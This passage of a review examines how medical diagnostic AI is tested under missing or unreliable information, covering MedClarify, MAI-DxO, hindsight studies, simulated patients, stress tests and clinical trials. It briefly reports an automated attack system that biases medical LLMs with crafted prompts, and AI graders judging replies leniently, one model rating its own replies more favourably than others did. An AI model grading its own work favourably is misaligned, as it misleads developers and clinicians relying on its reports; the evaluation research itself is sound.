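If a program has 40 possible questions, it can easily score each one and ask the best. But scoring questions one at a time can lead it to reject a question that would have been useful in combination with others. Planning several questions ahead soon requires much more computation, because there are 780 pairs of questions and 9,880 sets of three, and the best second question may depend on the first answer.

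In the hospital with unreliable answers, asking about the symptom once does not reduce the total harm, so a program that weighs harm would not ask. Suppose a nurse asks again later in different words, and patients' mistakes on the two occasions are independent. About 691 of the 1,000 patients deny the symptom twice. Only 25 of them (3.7%) have the disease, so the hospital can clear the whole group, and the total harm falls from 1,000 to about 810 units. The benefit depends on why patients misreport. Someone hiding a symptom will probably hide it twice, so the second denial adds very little information.

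Rules based on information gain can also undervalue tests that are useful only in combination. Suppose the level of some substance in the blood varies widely between healthy people, and a disease shows up only as a change from the patient's usual level, in either direction. Today's result and last year's may each provide 0 bits of information alone, even if the two together would settle the diagnosis.

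### MedClarify

Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026) applied information gain to LLMs in *MedClarify*. They used 469 cases from three collections: a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*), a set of medical exam questions called MedQA, and MediQ, a 2024 benchmark for models that ask questions. They first measured how much accuracy the model Llama 3.3-70B lost when they hid one kind of information and did not let it ask for more. Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points without laboratory results, 16.6 without imaging results, 7.2 without symptoms and 7.1 without examination findings. The ranking may partly reflect how people write medical puzzles, which often depend on a test result. In a first consultation, symptoms may be the only information available.

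MedClarify then tries to recover what is missing, in four steps.

1. The LLM lists five possible diagnoses and gives each a confidence score.
2. It writes four questions, each designed to count against the leading diagnosis and in favour of one of the others, plus a fifth to look for diseases that are not on the list.
3. For each question, the program instructs the LLM to assume a "yes" and then a "no", and to produce a new list of diagnoses each time. Half of the question's score depends on the fall in entropy. The rest rewards questions whose two lists differ in the kinds of disease they contain, and those that keep a broad range of diagnoses open.
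4. The program asks the highest-scoring question, revises the probabilities with Bayes' theorem and starts again. It stops after ten questions, or earlier if the leading diagnosis passes 97% or is more than 85 points ahead of the next.

The entropy part of the score gives "yes" and "no" equal weight, however unlikely one of them is. In the Bayes example, the unweighted average of 0.890 and 0.179 bits is 0.535, more than the initial 0.469 bits. The formula would therefore give the question a gain of −0.066 bits and rank it below a question that provides no information. The other parts of the score might offset this error, which will be largest for questions that nearly everyone answers the same way, including many about rare, dangerous conditions.

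The stopping rule is also risky because it doesn't account for harm. If the headache patient's answer rules out migraine, the probability of tension-type headache rises to 98% and that of the bleed to 2%. MedClarify would then stop without asking about the bleed.

In the hardest test, Wong and colleagues hid everything except the patient's demographic details and main complaint. They compared MedClarify with a system in which the same LLM generated questions without guidance.

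| Cases | Correct with unguided questions | Correct with MedClarify |
|---|---|---|
| *NEJM* | 28.0% | 36.1% |
| MediQ | 41.2% | 46.1% |
| MedQA | 44.3% | 48.4% |

On average, MedClarify was 5.7 points more accurate than the unguided system and 26.9 points more accurate than the LLM answering immediately. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from asking questions at all. MedClarify used slightly fewer questions (9.0 against 9.8), and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was smaller (16 points against 37). Some of its advantage may come from how it updates probabilities rather than from better questions.

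In one case, a 50-year-old man had been in severe pain in his lower chest for an hour. The unguided system asked about his left arm, palpitations and swollen legs, and diagnosed a heart problem. MedClarify asked whether the pain spread to his back, whether he had vomited and whether he had been drinking, and correctly diagnosed an inflamed pancreas.

GPT-5.1, a stronger model, gained less from the guidance. Its accuracy on the MediQ cases rose from 48.1% to 50.4%, a difference of about three patients.

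The simulated patient probably made the task easier than a real consultation. It was an LLM with the complete case file, including any results hidden from the diagnosing model. When the researchers hid only the imaging results in the *NEJM* cases, MedClarify's questions raised accuracy by 23.7 points compared with answering immediately. Real patients often can't describe what their scans showed, so a clinic would have to order the scan or find the report.

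### MAI-DxO

Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which King and Nori described in 2025, can order tests as well as ask questions. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a fuller study of it in *Science* in October 2026. On very hard *NEJM* cases, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, while generalist physicians who could consult reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) adds that physicians without reference materials solved 22% of the hard cases, so textbooks and internet searches closed less than a quarter of the gap with MAI-DxO.

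MAI-DxO uses one LLM to play five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, and the second picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the others' work for consistency. Together they decide whether to ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis.

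In the simulated *NEJM* cases described by Nori and colleagues, the physician or program starts with two or three sentences about the patient. A second LLM, called the gatekeeper, has the full published case and reveals a finding only in reply to a specific request. It refuses vague requests, such as one for "blood work", and does not interpret results.

At first, the gatekeeper replied "Not Available" when the published case did not include a requested test. Nori and colleagues realised that this reply implied the test was irrelevant to the diagnosis, so the evaluation itself had created a form of informative missingness. They changed the gatekeeper to invent a realistic result consistent with the rest of the case, without revealing that it was invented. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possible problems and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

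The researchers also counted costs, charging $300 for each visit (a round of questions) and an American health system's list price for each test. In the 2025 experiments, OpenAI's o3 model working alone was right 78.6% of the time and spent an average of $7,850 per case. A version of MAI-DxO that used the same model but kept to a budget was right 79.9% of the time and spent about $2,400. For a model that was already strong, the virtual panel helped mainly by avoiding unnecessary tests.

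One patient was in hospital for alcohol withdrawal and had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and a recording of brain activity, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO considered poisons available in a hospital, asked about hand sanitiser and confirmed the diagnosis with a blood test, for $795. The saving depended on an honest answer, which the gatekeeper always gives, but a real patient might well deny drinking the sanitiser.

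The hard cases included no healthy people or people with harmless complaints, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system raises false alarms. The physicians were generalists, who would normally send such patients to a specialist. The emergency cases in the *Science* study partly address the first limitation because they are more typical. MAI-DxO's lead was smaller on those cases (33 points instead of 47). Microsoft has since begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

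### Why models miss decisive facts

LLMs can often recognise a decisive fact but fail to request it. Ling (2026) measured this gap in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, using 181 cases that a model diagnosed correctly when it saw all the information. In one condition, the model started with the opening description and requested facts one at a time. In the other, it read every fact in the case except the diagnosis and ranked the most useful ones. A fresh run of the model then diagnosed the case from only the opening description and the top-ranked facts.

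| Number of requests, or of facts picked in hindsight | Correct when requesting facts | Correct with facts picked in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8% | 55.8% |
| 3 | 33.1% | 73.5% |
| 6 | 42.0% | 75.7% |
| 12 | 52.5% | 77.3% |

About a quarter of the model's requests (25.3%) repeated information it already had and 16.0% matched nothing in the case, so three requests produced an average of only 2.09 new facts. The next request produced something new only 42.8% of the time after a repeat and 34.2% of the time after a request that matched nothing. Switching to a different kind of information tended to work better after a repeat, but staying with the same kind worked better after a request that matched nothing.

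Wasted requests explain only part of the gap. When the facts were chosen in hindsight but limited to the number the model had obtained in three requests, they still led to the right diagnosis in 63.0% of cases. Offering the model a menu of topics with the results hidden did not help either. In 64.6% of cases, it failed to find the most useful fact within six requests.

Ling then added one fact that the model had missed to cases it had misdiagnosed. Adding the top-ranked fact corrected the diagnosis 38.8 percentage points more often than adding a comparison fact from the same case, but for the third-ranked fact the difference was only 10.3 points. This is direct evidence that the missing facts caused some of the errors, although the comparison used just 33 cases.

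Ling also found that the facts from the first three requests changed the model's probabilities almost as much as the first three hindsight facts did, but raised the probability of the correct diagnosis by only 8 points, compared with 30 for the hindsight facts. This matters for systems such as MedClarify because entropy also falls when a model becomes more confident in the wrong disease. A program that relies on the model's own probabilities would count that as information gained.

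Nobody could close the whole gap, because hindsight includes knowing how the tests turned out. A positive test for a rare infection is useful once someone has seen it, but a doctor who ordered every such test in advance would mostly get negative results. Ling therefore treats hindsight as a reference point, not a realistic target. Some of the gap does seem avoidable, though. In a separate test on 200 cases, gathering evidence in a more structured way improved accuracy by 14.5 points over unguided requests.

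The paper's main text names GPT-5.5 as the model studied, but its appendix says that DeepSeek V3.2 requested the facts and made the diagnoses, while GPT-5.5 graded them. The general pattern holds either way, because all four models that Ling compared on a shared set of 59 cases did better with hindsight, although one model's improvement could have been due to chance.

### Simulated patients and real mistakes

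These experiments show how well models choose questions when the answers are reliable, because the simulated patients did not forget, exaggerate or lie. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that MedClarify may perform less well in practice than in their tests, where the simulated patient used only the facts in its file. Microsoft's gatekeeper replied in clinical language, as if a doctor had already interpreted the patient's account. Ling's program returned at most one fact from the case per request.

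*MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to make simulated patients less perfect. Its dataset combines 1.3 million artificial cases, the records of 68,346 emergency patients in Boston and 415 cases from published reports. For each symptom, a language model trained to write like a chatbot user produces several phrasings in advance. Some are precise ("I have been experiencing blurred vision"), some are colloquial, and some are second-hand, such as a man saying his wife has noticed that he seems confused. During the conversation, a second model picks from these phrasings, so the patient can be vague but can't invent new symptoms.

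The dataset distinguishes symptoms that a patient denies from those that nobody has mentioned, so researchers can check whether a model wrongly assumes that an unmentioned symptom is absent. They can also grade mistakes by the harm they would do. Chouayfati and colleagues give the example of a patient with a three-week headache caused by giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause permanent blindness. A model that asks only about stress, screen time, water intake and family history, and then diagnoses a tension headache, delays urgent treatment. The grading scheme has separate categories for recommending a treatment that is dangerous for the patient's real disease and for leaving out critical advice.

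MTDiag's software can also hide facts or add noise to imitate patients who are forgetful or have little medical knowledge. But Chouayfati and colleagues have not yet produced or checked such simulated patients on a large scale, and they tested no diagnostic models, so their work does not show how much accuracy a model would lose.

Hiding facts at random does not fully imitate real patients, because their mistakes can depend on the disease. The figure of 0.048 bits applies when sick and healthy people misreport at the same rates. If only 50% of sick people who have the symptom report it, while 70% of healthy people who have it still do, the value of asking falls to 0.018 bits. A simulation that used the same rates for everyone would therefore overstate that value by a factor of more than two. Researchers also cannot rely on an LLM to make human mistakes unprompted, as Bean and colleagues found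 with simulated chatbot users.

The choice of patients can also make a simulation too easy. Chouayfati and colleagues wanted people who might consult a chatbot, so they excluded emergency patients who had arrived by ambulance, were in extreme pain or could not tell the nurse how much pain they were in. Of the patients admitted to the hospital, they kept only those with at least one emergency department diagnosis that matched a final diagnosis. These choices are reasonable for testing chatbots, but they remove many of the patients who would have had the most trouble giving a history, and many whose first account misled the doctors.

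## Testing diagnostic models on realistic data

In a typical medical test set, someone has already filled the gaps in each case, resolved its contradictions and confirmed the diagnosis. A model can do much better on such cases than in a clinic. Suppose it is right for 95% of patients with complete records and 70% of those with gaps. In a clinic where 40% of patients have gaps, it will be right for 85% of all patients, but its accuracy on a test restricted to complete records will be 95%. Such a test may also leave out the patients who matter most. In the accident example, dropping everyone who can't report their medicines removes 60 of the 100 patients with brain injuries.

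Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, recalls that poor data quality was one of the biggest challenges in Babytalk, a project he worked on around 2010. He complains that papers reporting impressive results from LLMs usually assume perfect data. Sivanathan and colleagues cite two reviews that support him. In one, only 5% of 519 evaluations of LLMs in healthcare published up to early 2024 used data from real patient care. In the other, only 19 of 4,609 studies published up to late 2025 were prospective randomised trials with real patients.

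Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. *Position*, a 2026 conference paper on clinical AI, argues that benchmarks should help developers pick promising models but should not justify using those models on patients. Many systems that were accurate on old records have failed in practice, while others with modest benchmark scores have helped patients.

### Hiding and corrupting inputs

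A cheap alternative is a stress test, in which testers take cases with known diagnoses, delete or alter some of the inputs, and measure how the model's answers change.

Which values testers delete matters as much as how many. Suppose the accident hospital later learns what all 1,000 patients take and uses these complete records to test the complete-case model, with software that enters "no" for a missing answer. If the testers delete 150 answers at random, the model predicts about 6 brain injuries among those patients when there are 15. If they delete the answers of the 150 patients who couldn't speak, the model still predicts about 6, but there are 60. Deleting answers at random therefore reveals the model's error but greatly understates how large it would be at the hospital.

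Testers can copy the pattern of missing values from the clinic that plans to use the model, fill them in the way the clinic will, and add the measurement errors its instruments make. They will still miss any cause of missing values that the records don't show. Running the model in the clinic without letting anyone act on its output avoids this problem, but it can't show how doctors would respond to the model. Researchers tested Google's breast screening system this way in Britain.

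Other stress tests are used to find a model's weak points. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that attacks medical LLMs, and found that prompts designed to trigger a cognitive bias altered the models' recommendations in 81% of fairness tests. This shows that the weakness exists, but the 81% rate does not measure how often ordinary patients would trigger it, because the system is built to make models fail.

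### Answering without the image

In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025, later published in *Nature Medicine*), Gu, Fu and colleagues tested whether models need the images they are supposed to interpret. They gave six models multiple-choice questions from two medical journals. Each question had a short case description and at least one image. Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the *NEJM* questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the *JAMA* questions. The text alone may be enough to answer many of the questions, so answering correctly without the images is not necessarily a fault.

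The researchers therefore picked 175 *NEJM* questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Some asked only for the diagnosis. GPT-5 was right 66% of the time with the image and 38% without it, while random guessing would score 20%. It therefore kept more than a third of its advantage over guessing without the image. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 did about as well as GPT-5 when they also had no image.

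The answer options seem to have helped GPT-5 answer without the image, because its accuracy fell to 20% when the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. It may have learned which diagnoses tend to be correct in questions of this kind, or seen some of the questions in training. Replacing just one wrong option with "Unknown" let the models decline to answer, but they mostly ruled it out, and their accuracy rose by 5 to 8 points.

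Without the image, GPT-4o scored 3.4%, the lowest of the group, because it usually refused to answer. But a doctor would want a model to refuse if it had not received the scan.

In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that matched a different option. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which suggests that it often failed to revise its answer to fit the new image. However, some of the new images may have been harder to interpret.

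The prompts told the models to reply only with one of the options, and a student in an exam would guess too. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that a model would confidently diagnose a patient from a scan it never received. They are better evidence about the benchmark, because a score of 66% doesn't mean that the model interpreted 66% of the images correctly. Newer models did better than older ones even in the harder tests, so some of the progress on benchmarks is real.

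### Half a message and four AI graders

A patient's message to a chatbot has no answer options for a model to exploit. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) took 50 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations for testing models, and deleted the second half of the user's last message. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then replied to each one. A good reply would point out that information was missing, express doubt or ask a question, rather than give a definite answer as though the message were complete.

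An answer key can't determine which replies are cautious enough, so the same four models graded all 200. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is also a physician, graded 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written each one. The table shows how the AI graders and the independent clinicians judged those 50.

| Grader | Replies judged appropriately cautious |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% |
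| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% |
| More lenient clinician | 70% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| Stricter clinician | 52% |

All four AI graders were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician. The two clinicians gave the same verdict on just 74% of the replies, so doctors also disagree about how much caution is enough. Even when all four AI graders approved a reply, the stricter clinician rejected it about a quarter of the time.

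The choice of grader also changed the ranking of the models. GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own replies overconfident, while the other three graders put the figure at 30%. GPT-5.5 graded every model leniently, which explains part of the difference, and the rest could be chance because the sample was small. Still, a developer who uses a model to grade itself risks getting an overly favourable result.

The deletions were crude. The 50 replies that the clinicians graded came from only 33 different messages. Of these, 24 broke off in the middle of a word, 14 still contained enough information for an answer, and 7 asked for tasks such as rewriting a text, where medical caution is irrelevant. A broken word also gives the model a sign that something is missing, which it would not get from a real patient who forgets a symptom.

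These flaws don't seem to explain the graders' leniency. On the 28 replies to clinical messages that had lost necessary information, the gap between the AI graders and the majority verdict of the three human graders widened from 21 to 29 percentage points. But Afrasyab alone decided which messages belonged in this group.

In another of Afrasyab's tests, the patient's description was deleted from a set of exam questions. All four models appeared to fail 86% to 92% of the time because they picked an answer instead of responding that there was too little information. These failure rates were misleading, since many of the questions were so short that a reader could answer them without the deleted part. Clinicians therefore need to check that each deletion removes something necessary to answer the question.

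### Which patients clinical studies admit

Studies in clinics can have similar problems if they select patients who are easy to diagnose. The table compares the main 2026 studies of the diagnostic reasoning or safety of three systems. AMIE, a Google program, interviews patients by text chat. MIRA, developed in Germany, works inside a simulated hospital record system. AI Consult reviews clinicians' notes in Kenya.

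| Program | Patients | Source of the history | Who decided on care |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE | 98 people with urgent care appointments in Boston | The patients, typing to the program | Their clinicians |
| MIRA | More than 500 past emergency cases | A second AI program using hospital records | MIRA, in a simulation |
| AI Consult | 1,469 visits to primary care clinics | Notes written by clinicians | The clinicians |

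In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) enrolled only patients who had a single main complaint and whom triage staff had judged not to need emergency care. Patients also had to speak English, already belong to the clinic and use a computer instead of a phone. They excluded pregnant women and people with mental health complaints. Over half of the 1,452 urgent care visits the clinic scheduled during the study were for people over 60, but the participants tended to be younger.

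AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients (90%), and its first choice matched the final diagnosis for 55 (56%). These figures depend on the final diagnoses being correct, but no test had confirmed them for 52 patients. The clinicians had also received AMIE's list before the appointment, so it may have influenced some of the diagnoses they recorded.

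A doctor watched every chat and could stop it if the patient seemed to be at risk, but none of the 100 completed chats needed to be stopped. Even for patients selected this carefully, zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of needed stops of up to about 3%. The supervising doctors spoke up three times, once to ask about symptoms and rule out an emergency.

Two other patients had to leave the study during the chat because they wanted to discuss a pregnancy and a mental health problem, although the clinic had recorded different reasons for their visits. Removing them followed the rules, but patients who use a history-taking program will often have a different reason for coming than the one they stated.

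TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) reports that MIRA diagnosed patients more accurately than the physicians it was compared with. According to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, the cases came from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records, and an AI program played the patient, taking its answers from those records.

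Sivanathan and colleagues point out that the researchers excluded cases with incomplete documentation and that the history came from discharge summaries, which doctors write when a patient leaves. By then the doctor usually knows the diagnosis and may have recorded mainly the symptoms that fit it, so MIRA could have received better clues than anyone had when the patient arrived. Its developers acknowledge that their virtual patients may give a more structured account than people do in real emergencies.

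The Kenyan study, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), is closer to ordinary practice. Doctors reviewed records from 16 clinics where AI Consult, then running on GPT-4o, advised clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians. The reviewers considered 23% of the officers' initial notes inadequate or in need of significant improvement, so the program often worked from poor information.

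The model's advice followed local guidelines in 99% of visits, but it made a harmful recommendation in 115 (7.8%). Reviewers rated 37 of these as major safety concerns. Clinicians adopted at least part of the harmful advice in 67 cases, and follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. Even if follow-up missed nothing, zero out of 67 is compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 4%.

The program also helped remove a risk from the clinicians' own notes in 118 visits. The reviewers had safety concerns about 37% of the initial notes, so care without the AI advice would also have been imperfect.

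Some of the program's mistakes involved missing or misunderstood data. In one case it stated that there were no signs of dehydration when the note did not mention hydration, treating missing information as a negative finding. It also flagged an oxygen reading of 95% as abnormal without allowing for Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. The reviewers could catch these errors from the records, but could not detect a dangerous symptom that nobody had asked about.

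Two further studies in the same clinics tested whether the program improved care. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) found that clinicians with access to a later version made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those without it, across about 40,000 visits. OpenAI, whose models the program uses, took part in that study.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report a trial with 9,691 patients that randomly assigned clinical officers to work with or without a generative AI decision support program. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the program and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the result favoured the program, but the difference was not statistically significant. Officers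 with the program recorded appropriate diagnoses more often. The trial was too small to rule out rare harms, and detecting a modest difference in deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

### Whether exclusions hide the main risk

Sivanathan and colleagues argue that studies like these cannot show that an LLM is safe to triage patients on its own. The main danger is that a patient with a serious disease doesn't mention the decisive symptom and the program doesn't ask about it. Studies often don't test for this because they screen out emergencies or supply histories that clinicians have already completed. Saenz's telemedicine study excluded patients with several unrelated problems or a very uncertain diagnosis, and its best-known figure covers only the cases in which the program was confident.

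Small samples make the problem worse. If a program would miss a dangerous disease in one urgent care patient in 500, a study of 100 unselected patients would have only an 18% chance of including such a case. Screening out emergencies lowers that chance further.

Testing arguably has to begin with lower-risk patients, because it would be wrong to let an unproven program decide whether someone with severe chest pain goes to hospital. The AMIE researchers started with ten patients, then paused recruiting to review the data, including every transcript. Sivanathan and colleagues accept the need for such care and call the study responsible, but they object to using its results as evidence about patients it did not include.

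Both sides can therefore agree on where to start, but moving on to riskier patients is harder. Emergency patients could answer the program's questions while staff treat them as usual and ignore its advice. This would add many of the missing cases at little risk, as long as the questions didn't delay treatment, but it would leave out people too ill to answer.

Sivanathan and colleagues prefer to begin with simulated patients. One of their three requirements for such tests is that the testers know the true diagnosis and the right level of care, but withhold varying amounts of the patient's history.

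Second, the score should reflect harm. A program should lose marks for sending home a patient with a dangerous condition, for referring everyone to hospital, and for failing to recommend something the patient needs. In one benchmark of 4,249 management decisions, 76.6% of the errors were omissions of this last kind.

Third, the testers should validate the simulation. Clinicians should be unable to tell its transcripts from real ones, dangerous diseases should be as common and varied as in real life, and success in the simulation should predict success with real patients. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because checking it requires the studies of real patients that the simulation is supposed to precede. The headache study, which provides much of the evidence for the argument, has not met it.

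### Reporting standards

Readers can judge how realistic a test was only if the researchers describe the test data. Under TRIPOD+AI, a reporting checklist for prediction model studies published in 2024, researchers should report how and when they measured each predictor, how much data was missing, how they handled the gaps, and how the test data differed from the data used to build the model. They should also explain how to handle poor or unavailable inputs when applying the model to a new patient. The AMIE researchers followed TRIPOD-LLM, a version for language models.

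PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, helps readers judge whether a study's methods could have biased its results. Its criteria include whether the researchers measured predictors in the same way for all participants and handled missing data appropriately. A study that reports dropping every patient with missing data can fully follow TRIPOD+AI and still do badly on PROBAST+AI.

Compliance was poor before these tools appeared. In a 2022 review of 152 studies that used machine learning to build clinical prediction models, Nijman and colleagues found that 56 reported nothing about missing data. Among the other 96 studies, 65 deleted patients or predictors with missing data, and only eight used multiple imputation. Whittle and colleagues' review found similar neglect of measurement error. Both reviews cover older studies, so they don't show whether the new standards have helped.

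### Monitoring and regulation

A realistic test can become outdated when a hospital changes its instruments or recording habits. The hospital can look for the effects of such changes by monitoring how often each input is missing, how its values are distributed and how many patients the model flags. These checks are quick, but the hospital has to compare the model's probabilities with final diagnoses to know whether they are still right.

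That comparison can be misleading if the model's output determines who gets tested. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease and the model flags 80 of them. Only flagged patients get a scan, and 5 of the 20 missed patients return later and receive the correct diagnosis. The hospital's records then contain 85 cases, 80 of which the model flagged, so the model's sensitivity appears to be 94% when it is 80%. Scanning a random tenth of the unflagged patients would find about two of the missed cases and reveal the problem, but it would cost money and expose mostly healthy people to an extra test.

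In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software that counts as a medical device, including programs that analyse medical images. Software that only advises clinicians may not count as a device if it doesn't analyse images or signals and the clinician can independently review the basis for its advice. Some LLM tools for doctors may therefore reach clinics without FDA review.

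In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance for the AI devices that it reviews. In the draft, the FDA asks manufacturers to explain how they collected and cleaned their data, how well the data represent the intended patients, and how they established the reference diagnoses. It also encourages them to plan how they will monitor performance after release. Such guidance is not legally binding.

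The FDA requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices. But a model whose probabilities gradually become less accurate may never cause an event that anyone recognises as a malfunction. No general FDA rule requires manufacturers to keep measuring the accuracy of every AI device, although the agency can impose conditions on particular devices. In September 2025 it asked the public for advice on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use.

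The EU's AI Act goes further on paper. It treats AI as high-risk if it is, or is part of, a medical device that needs an independent assessment before sale, as most diagnostic software does. Developers of such systems must use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also take into account the setting in which people will use the system and make it resilient to errors and inconsistencies. After release, they must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime.

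The Act also requires hospitals to monitor how a high-risk system operates and, where they control the input data, to ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. A hospital that changed how it recorded patients' medicines would therefore have a reason to check whether its model still worked.

None of these high-risk requirements applied to medical devices in December 2026. The Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the starting date, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as 2 August 2028. Until the requirements take effect, the EU's existing medical device rules apply. They require manufacturers to monitor their products after sale but contain no provisions specifically for AI training data.
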